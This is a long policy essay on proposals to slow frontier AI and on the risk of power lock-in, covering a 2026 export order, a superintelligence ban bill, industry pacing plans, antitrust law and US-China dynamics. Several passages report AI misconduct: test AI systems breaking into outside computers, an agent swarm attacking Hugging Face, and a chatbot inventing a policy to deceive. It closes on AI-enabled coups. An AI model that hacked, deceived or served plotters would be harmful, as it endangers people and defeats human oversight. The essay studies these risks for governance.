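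The order was an export control. American law counts giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, so the letter also affected people on work visas at American AI companies. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose an interim control on an emerging technology by informing a single company that it needs a licence. Officials used similar letters in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China. They had not used one this way against a finished AI model, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation. The order had no end date, and HEAL Security, a cybersecurity news service, reports that it would stay in force until the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed or cancelled it by letter.

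At first the public heard only that the reason was national security. Three days later Reuters obtained the letter, which cited a risk that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). That is a serious worry, but it doesn't explain why a Canadian hospital or Anthropic's own foreign engineers should lose access. Anthropic instead thought officials might have misunderstood some security flaws in Fable 5, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026).

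Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). A private letter from one cabinet secretary met few of these conditions.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order. Anthropic could again provide the technology to approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June.

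### What one official could do alone

Lutnick needed no vote, published rule or hearing. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). A company could dispute the second claim, because the 2018 law tells the president to identify emerging technologies through an interagency process. But it would have trouble doing so in court, because the same law exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which people normally use to challenge federal agencies. It could still bring constitutional claims. Anyone who wilfully violates export controls faces up to 20 years in prison.

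The partial easing may be the most worrying step for anyone concerned about entrenchment. For four days, the best model an organisation could use depended on whether its name was on a government list. This applied selective permission to a model instead of a chip. The list was short-lived and may have been a sensible way to restore service to trusted users first, but the company had no published standard for judging who belonged on it.

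Anthropic also had reason to fear being singled out. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had challenged the label in court. The June order came from a different department, under a different law and for a different stated reason, so the two disputes may be unrelated. But outsiders could not easily check, because the government had not published its evidence. A president who wanted to punish a disobedient AI company could send a similar letter and give a similar reason.

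In *Locked Down*, Leicht warns that blind trust in security measures could put frontier AI under the control of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He wants governments to divide this power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and third parties, rather than ignore the security risks. Under such an arrangement, Lutnick might still have been able to stop access within a day, but someone else would have had to agree for the order to continue.

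This episode is fairly weak evidence about lock-in. Anthropic could keep training models and its competitors could keep selling theirs, so the episode was not a slowdown in the usual sense. No other country or company had agreed to it. It also ended quickly, possibly because many paying customers noticed the loss at once. But the withdrawal letter lifted the restriction on two models without limiting what Commerce could do about the next one, so the power behind the order remains.

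### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. They were responding partly to the summer's incidents in which AI systems under test broke into other organisations' computers. The bill would permanently ban ASI, temporarily pause other advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to license systems after the pause.

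The bill's definition of ASI is broader than the usual one, and it changed during September. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The press release for the introduced bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. That part resembles MIRI's definition, but the part about human abilities covers much more, because an AI could be somewhat better than people at most intellectual work without being able to defeat them.

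The pause would begin immediately and apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). That threshold is ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty and high enough to exclude DeepSeek-V3. A thousand H100s would need nearly four months to reach it at the speed MIRI's team assumes, so the pause would affect few companies and almost no individuals. But at the eight-month halving time that Carlsmith cites, the department might have to lower the threshold tenfold in a little over two years.

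Once the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any ASI. A board of experts would advise the department.

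Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* defines as forcing a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls. The domestic pause would not depend on any of these succeeding, which makes it the part of the bill that most risks letting freer countries fall behind. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear diplomacy with Gorbachev. The comparison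 is only partly reassuring, because Reagan kept building American missiles while he waited for Soviet agreement.

The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, although several current employees of AI companies endorsed it. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They wanted Democrats to prioritize it if the party won both chambers in the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Even then, President Trump could veto it, and in September he told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence.

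Some critics think the bill would do too much harm even if it worked. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, says more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, and calls a ban on such advances a profound mistake. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

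### How each restriction would end

A statute is slower to pass than a letter and usually harder to undo. That makes its ending conditions more important.

| Restriction | Who it covers | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | One company and its foreign users | Another letter from the Commerce Department |
| Pause in the Sanders-Casar bill | Everyone training systems with at least 10²⁵ operations | A fully staffed department with clear rules |
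| Charters under the bill | Every company that builds or sells advanced AI | A new act of Congress |
| Ban on ASI | Every person or entity | A new act of Congress |
| Data-centre moratorium that Sanders proposed in March 2026 | Everyone building new data centres | An act of Congress that protects the public from AI |

The pause would have no expiry date, but the condition for ending it is at least achievable. Officials would have to hire staff and write rules, which governments routinely do. They would not have to prove that ASI was safe, the kind of condition Carlsmith objects to. The earlier moratorium, in a bill that the U.S. Senate (2026) referred to its commerce committee, would depend on Congress agreeing about AI, which could take much longer.

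Even so, a president would have a lot of influence over how long the pause lasted. The Department of Homeland Security opened in March 2003, less than four months after Congress created it, mostly by absorbing existing agencies. By contrast, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022. A president who wanted the pause to continue could delay nominating officials, and one who wanted it to end could staff the department quickly and approve weak rules. A deadline for the rules would help, especially if Congress had to vote on any extension.

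*Radical Optionality* describes a dilemma in which governments may lock in badly designed rules if they act too early, and lose the chance to govern AI at all if they act too late. A pause that costs companies billions of dollars would put the new department under pressure to finish quickly, and the permanent charter system would begin with whatever rules the department had managed to write.

The sponsors' summary lists no sunset clause for the ban or the department, and no special procedure for appeals. Companies could normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, either to challenge a refused charter as arbitrary or to ask a judge to order the department to act if it delayed unreasonably. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Unless the final text removed these rights, a company refused a charter would have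 much better legal protection than Anthropic had in June.

A statute would still leave the president discretion, however. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement while his government negotiated a sale. A president who favoured superintelligence could fail to enforce a ban on it, or enforce the ban only against companies that had displeased him.

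The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, falls between the June letter and a ban. It would require the most advanced developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the Homeland Security Department could order emergency action against a system capable of catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The bill would give officials a clearer purpose than export law does. But the homeland security secretary and the two officials consulted all work for the president, so consultation would be a weak check on a president who wanted to misuse the power.

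### Keeping the regulator out of the laboratory

Carlsmith's aviation example suggests checking whether the regulator in these proposals also builds what it approves, because a regulator that doesn't has no competitor to suppress.

American nuclear policy supports the idea. The Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created in 1946, promoted nuclear power and built weapons while also regulating private reactors. Critics complained mainly that it was too lenient toward an industry it wanted to expand, not that it was tyrannical. In 1974 Congress split it up, giving safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to another agency. The split also meant that no single agency could both build reactors and decide who else was allowed to.

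On this test, the Sanders-Casar bill does better than a centralised project. Its department would inspect and license AI without owning the best systems, and several companies could hold charters at once. A 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley does less well. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI and would fine companies that didn't comply at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The department runs national laboratories with some of the world's largest supercomputers, which gives it technical expertise but also means it could start developing frontier AI while judging everyone else's.

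*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) objects to any regulation of how people develop models, as opposed to how they use them. It warns that such rules could create a power imbalance severe enough to destroy society, with effects that might be irreversible. The concern is reasonable for a charter system, which could leave a few large companies with capabilities that nobody else was allowed to match. It applies less to a universal ban on ASI, since the chartered companies could not legally build it either.

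The proposed ban might not apply to the federal government. The bill's summary says that no "person or entity" may develop ASI, but American courts generally presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government, as the Supreme Court did in 2019. The armed forces and intelligence agencies might therefore be covered only if the bill's definition of "entity" included them. If it didn't, the law would forbid companies to develop ASI while letting the president build one. That would be far more dangerous than the June order, but Congress could prevent it by adding one sentence to the bill.

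The comparison with aviation is also limited because aircraft makers and regulators broadly agree on what a safe aeroplane is, and everyone can see a crash. Nobody has a comparable test for AI safety, so officials would have to use more judgement, and a biased refusal would be harder to detect. The proposed department would also belong to the cabinet, so the president could normally dismiss its head at will. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is better protected against partisan licensing decisions because its five members serve staggered terms and no more than three can come from the same party. However, since 2025 the courts have been reconsidering how far Congress can shield such officials from dismissal.

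The pause might be less open to political abuse than the permanent licensing that would follow it, because it would stop every company above the threshold, including any run by the president's friends. Under the charter system, an official could approve one company and keep its rival waiting. The department could reduce this risk by publishing its tests and its reasons. It could also give a provisional charter to any applicant it had failed to answer within a fixed time, but a right to a quick court hearing would be safer, since automatic approval would be hard to defend for a system that might be catastrophic.

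### Broad definitions and severe penalties

The bill also targets what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar says the aim is partly to stop AI from building better versions of itself without human input.

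Some of the terms separate dangerous systems from ordinary ones more clearly than others. Officials could test whether a model helped people with a particular step in making a weapon, though they would have to keep some of the tests secret. Deception is much broader. An AI that bluffs well at poker can deceive a human, and so can a customer-service chatbot that invents a refund policy to end a conversation. A program that edits its own settings arguably modifies its functions. If the department read these phrases literally, it could find a violation in almost any advanced system and would then choose which companies to pursue.

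That matters more when the penalty is prison. The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and courts can strike down a law that is too vague. A ban on AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains leaves unclear whether the comparison is with the average person or the best specialist, and the number of domains depends on how one divides up intellectual work. Congress could reduce the problem by having the department specify test limits in advance and by reserving prison for people who knowingly exceeded them.

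But a precise test would be easier to evade. A company could train a model to score just under the limit, or leave out the ability that the test measured and add it later. This is presumably why the sponsors' early wording referred to systems that somebody could "easily" modify. Legislators have to choose between a vague rule that gives officials more power and a precise one that gives companies more room to cheat. One compromise is to let the department stop a system under a broad standard but allow criminal punishment only under a narrow one. A mistaken prison sentence does more lasting damage than a mistaken suspension, which costs money but can be reversed in court.

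Dissolving a company is also hard to reverse. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice over its work for Enron. Its clients left and it gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained. An AI company facing dissolution would have a strong incentive to settle even if it thought it was innocent, and officials could use the settlement to ask for things the law did not require, such as access to its models. To guard against this, Congress could delay any dissolution until appeals had finished but let officials stop the dangerous training immediately.

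Strong penalties may still be reasonable. A fine is too weak to deter someone who is deliberately trying to build a system that could kill everyone, especially a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The maximum prison term is also the same as the existing one for violating export controls. It is unusual, though, to combine that maximum with definitions that depend so heavily on official interpretation.

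### Free speech, code and AI research

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects scientific writing as well as political opinion, and several courts have applied it to computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed an export licence. A panel of federal appeals judges ruled in 1999 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction that stops speech before it happens. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules in 2000, before the rehearing took place. Another appeals court ruled that year, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

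The government can sometimes restrict code even when it is protected as speech. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against websites that posted a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed. The government can generally restrict conduct that includes some expression if it has an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. National security can justify broader restrictions. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice, even about peaceful ways of settling disputes.

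These decisions suggest, though they don't settle, how courts would treat different restrictions on AI:

- A limit on large training runs would probably survive. Running thousands of chips for months is mainly an industrial activity, and the government's reason for limiting it has nothing to do with anybody's opinions.
- A ban on releasing a trained model's weights is harder to predict. Weights are digital information, like source code, but people can't read billions of numbers to learn the programmer's ideas. A court might treat publishing them more like distributing a machine.
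- A ban on publishing a paper about better training methods would face the greatest difficulty. It would stop researchers from communicating ideas to one another, and the government would have to show that publication would cause grave and immediate harm.

As its sponsors describe it, the bill mostly belongs in the first group, because it would prohibit developing and deploying certain systems, not discussing them. If officials treated publishing an algorithm as part of developing ASI, they would face the same constitutional problem as in the case against *The Progressive*, with weaker evidence that any particular article would lead to a weapon.

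Licensing creates a further problem when it covers speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled in *Freedman v. Maryland* that a film censor had to decide quickly, go to court to justify a refusal, and bear the burden of proof there. Those rules don't apply to licensing aeroplanes, but if judges decided that releasing model weights was speech, the department might have to meet similar conditions before blocking a release. That would limit its power, but it could also force officials to reveal dangerous details in court or let a release go ahead because they couldn't act in time.

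The June order raises the same issues less directly. Foreigners living in the United States have free-speech rights, and Americans also lost access to a tool that many use for reading and writing. But the government could argue that it was controlling a technology rather than a message. Export rules also largely exempt published software and technical information, so the same approach would be less effective against a model whose weights were freely available. A government worried about foreign military use would then have a reason to block publication in advance, which is the kind of restriction that faces the strongest constitutional objections.

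The First Amendment would restrict an international slowdown too. The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot free the American government from the Constitution. An American professor could therefore challenge a publication ban based on MIRI's draft, even if the United States had promised China to enforce it. This would protect American researchers from some of the worst abuses, but Chinese officials might doubt that the United States could keep the agreement.

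## The AI companies' own call to slow down

Some of the people such laws would restrict also want a way to slow down. On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi, reprints it in full. The signatories' only request was that the US government support international work on the technology and institutions governments would need to control the speed of automated AI research. They did not yet call for a slowdown. They argued that AI might soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition makes it very hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

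The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nearly half worked at Anthropic, where about one employee in ten signed, compared with one in thirty at OpenAI and one in fifty at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

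The signatories agreed on less than the shared text suggests. One OpenAI signatory wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another promised to fight any "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". The letter leaves open who would use the new tools, on what evidence, and when they would have to stop.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should already be slowing down. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he never explains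 how he reached this forecast.

Amodei does not want to halt training. He wants companies to take long enough to make their models safe, and thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each frontier company with nearly the same access as employees. They would check its safety practices and report incidents, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks.
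- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. These could cover training compute, the design of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Meanwhile they would restrict China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. They would also act against stolen models and unauthorised "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

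Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also said they supported a slowdown, though they disagreed about how to achieve it, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). President Trump opposed it.

### What had changed by December

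On 29 September six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies made these promises voluntarily, and Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* calls such self-regulation "tantamount today to no regulation".

On 30 November, Amodei asked for firmer rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The waiting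 period in his proposed law is 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days and needs each one to build the next. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12 per cent, and the proposed legal wait would lengthen it by 50 to 75 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the older model while they waited. Anthropic's wait would therefore slow development only modestly, while the legal one could slow it noticeably.

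The evaluators have started work at Anthropic, but Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Financial pressure may also weaken the companies' resolve to slow down. Anthropic, which has sold shares to the public, has a strong financial reason to resume full speed. Before the sale, it had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over ten years, about 80 per cent of it in contracts it could not cancel.

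### A light burden on the public and a heavier one on smaller companies

Amodei's plan would require almost nothing of ordinary people. Evaluators would inspect a few companies, not homes or private computers, and customers would mostly notice that better models arrived later. Blaze Media's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) warns that an international body could import foreign limits on speech. The First Amendment would still apply to such limits in the United States.

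However, the government would gain considerable power over AI companies. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account, says the November proposal would let officials block a model's training and internal use as well as its release, subject to a defined administrative process. That process would improve on the private letter that shut down Fable 5 in June. But officials could use the power to favour some companies, and a permanent speed limit would give them a reason to keep that power indefinitely.

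Smaller companies fear that the limits would protect the leaders. David Bellamy, who works for an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates that develops open-source AI, told NPR that under an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market. He puts his institute about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), expects that rivals that could no longer compete on quality would have to sell to the leaders or close.

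Critics are right that this would happen under a uniform freeze, but it would not happen under every slowdown. If every company had to stop improving its models, a six-month gap would last as long as the freeze. If the rule instead set a ceiling at the leaders' present level, a company six months behind could reach it in about six months if it kept up its pace. The leaders would still have more customers and money, but no longer a better model. A rule that slowed development only at the frontier would also help followers catch up.

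The cost of complying is a separate problem. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, or $200 million a year, which is more than many start-ups earn. Auditing a small developer would presumably take less work, but some audit costs are the same whatever the company's size. Il Foglio argues that Anthropic is trying to raise its rivals' costs, since its promise becomes a commercial advantage once the government imposes it on everyone else.

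Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the US Civil Aeronautics Board as a warning. The board decided which airlines could fly which routes, and it approved no new major carriers in 40 years. This was severe entrenchment but not lock-in, because Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and abolished the board at the end of 1984. The board owned no airline and still protected the established ones, which shows that separating a regulator from the companies it regulates is not enough to prevent such protection.

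The risk of lasting authoritarian rule is indirect. A government that wanted to control AI would find it easier to pressure three companies than thirty. Restricting access to the best models could also leave people without access poorly defended. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that attackers can make up for weaker models with more labour, so defenders need frontier models to stay ahead. A rule that slowed the development of new models but left existing ones widely available would avoid much of this problem.

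### Who watches the evaluators

Critics also question the evaluators' independence. Amodei named METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, as a suitable evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative notes that part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. These links are a good reason not to let Anthropic choose who inspects it, though they don't show that METR's findings are biased. Accenture's fee is a more direct conflict of interest.

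The Boeing 737 Max shows the danger of close relationships of this kind. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* blames competition with Airbus for Boeing's decision to hide the aircraft's limitations. The Federal Aviation Administration had also let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. Two crashes killed 346 people. AI evaluators would face less of this pressure if a public agency appointed them and companies paid for them through a common levy. The agency could also rotate them between companies.

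In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unrestrained commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning. Amodei's November essay partly answers this objection. Zvi quotes him as saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Townhall had criticized his first essay for ignoring liability.

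### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, which lawyers call the rule of reason. But they treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal "per se", without weighing their benefits. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a promise by AI companies to slow down together could count as a restriction on output. If it did, courts would probably find it illegal even if its purpose was safety.

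The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument of this kind in 1978. A society of professional engineers had banned competitive bidding by its members, arguing that pressure to cut prices would lead to dangerous work. The Court held that an industry could not defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself was harmful, and that such arguments should be made to Congress. AI companies could say that the danger from AI is much greater, but they would be making essentially the same argument.

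The companies can cooperate a good deal without an antitrust exemption. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that the same approach could cover sharing reports of AI incidents or weaknesses in models, but not discussing how fast to develop them. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

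The best reply to the charge that any cooperation creates a cartel is that companies can agree on a test for dangerous abilities and publish it for newcomers to use, while each still sets its own prices and release dates. This reply is weaker once a model must pass the test to be released. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company that helps set the threshold can influence whether a competitor's model passes. A public body should therefore set any compulsory threshold, even if companies supply much of the expertise.

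An agreement on pace needs more legal protection than shared tests do. Amodei has suggested government mediation or an antitrust waiver, and PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes his request as narrow. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

| Legal route | What it could cover | Who would supervise | Main weakness |
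|---|---|---|---|
| Official guidance | Shared tests and incident reports | Justice Department and FTC | States and private plaintiffs can still sue |
| A waiver from Congress | An agreement among companies on pace | Whichever agency Congress chooses | The largest companies may write the terms |
| A law that sets the limits | Every company above a threshold | A regulator and the courts | Companies may capture the regulator |

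The weakness of guidance is already apparent. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would delay improvements to paid AI services. Eleven states and the District of Columbia have also told federal officials that they oppose antitrust exceptions for particular industries, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*.

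A law that sets the limits avoids the antitrust problem, because companies can obey it without agreeing on anything with each other. They may also lobby for it together, since the Supreme Court has held that antitrust law does not prohibit competitors from jointly petitioning the government. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could order a temporary pause on improving frontier models and enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on running existing ones. Companies could comply with such an order without revealing their plans to rivals.

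If Congress preferred an antitrust waiver, it could model one on the Defense Production Act. That law allows companies to make voluntary agreements for national defence under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that an agreement less harmful to competition would not work, and each agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it. The government used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies for the pandemic. It is doubtful that the act covers agreements to produce less, but a waiver for AI could have the same safeguards and expire sooner.

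A waiver could also apply only when there is evidence of danger. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer stop certain work when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and that other developers pause related work until they have adequate precautions. In one version, a single auditor tests everyone's models. Companies would then have less need to exchange secrets, and the condition for ending a pause would be set in advance. However, this would let whoever controlled the test decide when work resumed.

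### Restraint by one side

China has more reason than the smaller American companies to suspect that the plan would keep it behind. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributes the description "Cold War playbook" to President Xi Jinping. It also quotes the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, which accused Amodei of trying to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. The accusation is partly fair, because Amodei wants a slowdown that doesn't sacrifice the American lead and would keep the export controls while asking for China's cooperation.

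Trump makes the opposite complaint, that only China would be happy about an American slowdown. This is the strongest objection to a slowdown by democracies alone, since an authoritarian state could then pull ahead.

The time a leading country can safely gain by slowing down depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and slows to half its former speed. If China continues at full speed, it catches up after 24 months. By then the United States has delayed its progress by 12 months, the length of its original lead. A gentler slowdown could last longer before China caught up, but it would gain the same 12 months. The result changes if export controls slow China too.

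| China's speed, compared with before | Time until it catches up | Delay the United States gains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 months | 12 months |
| 75% | 48 months | 24 months |
| 50% | Never | Half the length of the slowdown |

If the leader has a lead of *L* months and slows to a fraction *r* of its former speed, while its rival slows to a larger fraction *s*, the leader gains *L*(1 − *r*)/(*s* − *r*) months. Export controls increase this gain by making *s* smaller. Amodei's extra year or two therefore looks possible with a one-year lead and moderately effective controls. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a deal with China. If that failed, he would have the United States resume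 development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

China's progress may depend on America's, which the calculation doesn't account for. MTS Live's *America First* suggests that slowing American companies might also slow foreign open models, though it calls this speculation. Foreign developers that depend heavily on American methods and outputs would have less to copy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* recommends protecting the American advantage in compute and keeping secrets from Chinese spies. These measures fit well with a slowdown at home, but they would also deepen China's suspicion that it was the real target.

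It is also unclear how dangerous a small Chinese lead would be. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. That is a good objection to treating every month of lead as decisive, but it is weaker if AI can speed up AI research, because a small lead might then grow quickly. Unfortunately, Amodei thinks slowing down is most important when AI can speed up AI research.

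A freeze that bound both the United States and China would remove the fear of being overtaken, provided each could verify that the other was complying. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, has proposed that both stop training and releasing new models until they can ensure that people will keep control of AI. The two countries would still have to agree on where to stop. If each stopped at its current level, China would have to accept second place. If they set a common ceiling, China could catch up, which the United States might refuse to allow. Either arrangement would encourage a race less than export controls alone, which restrict China but leave American companies free to continue.

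The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that any AI treaty probably wouldn't hold, because four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But three of them, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined it. The fourth, North Korea, joined and later left to build a bomb. This suggests that states outside an agreement are a bigger problem than members who break it, so an AI treaty without China would be of limited use.

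The two governments have at least begun to talk. After Trump met Xi in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei welcomed the hotline in his November essay. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either country may train.

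## Lock-in risk with and without a slowdown

A hotline leaves the United States and China free to keep racing to develop AI, and a race could end in lock-in even if no treaty or AI regulator exists. Anyone judging the dangers of a slowdown has to compare them with the risk of lock-in from a race.

### Coups that need few people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could let plotters seize power without the cooperation of the many people they have historically needed. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, elite Soviet troops did not storm the Russian parliament as the plotters wanted, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems that operated the weapons and did the officials' work might obey the plotters.

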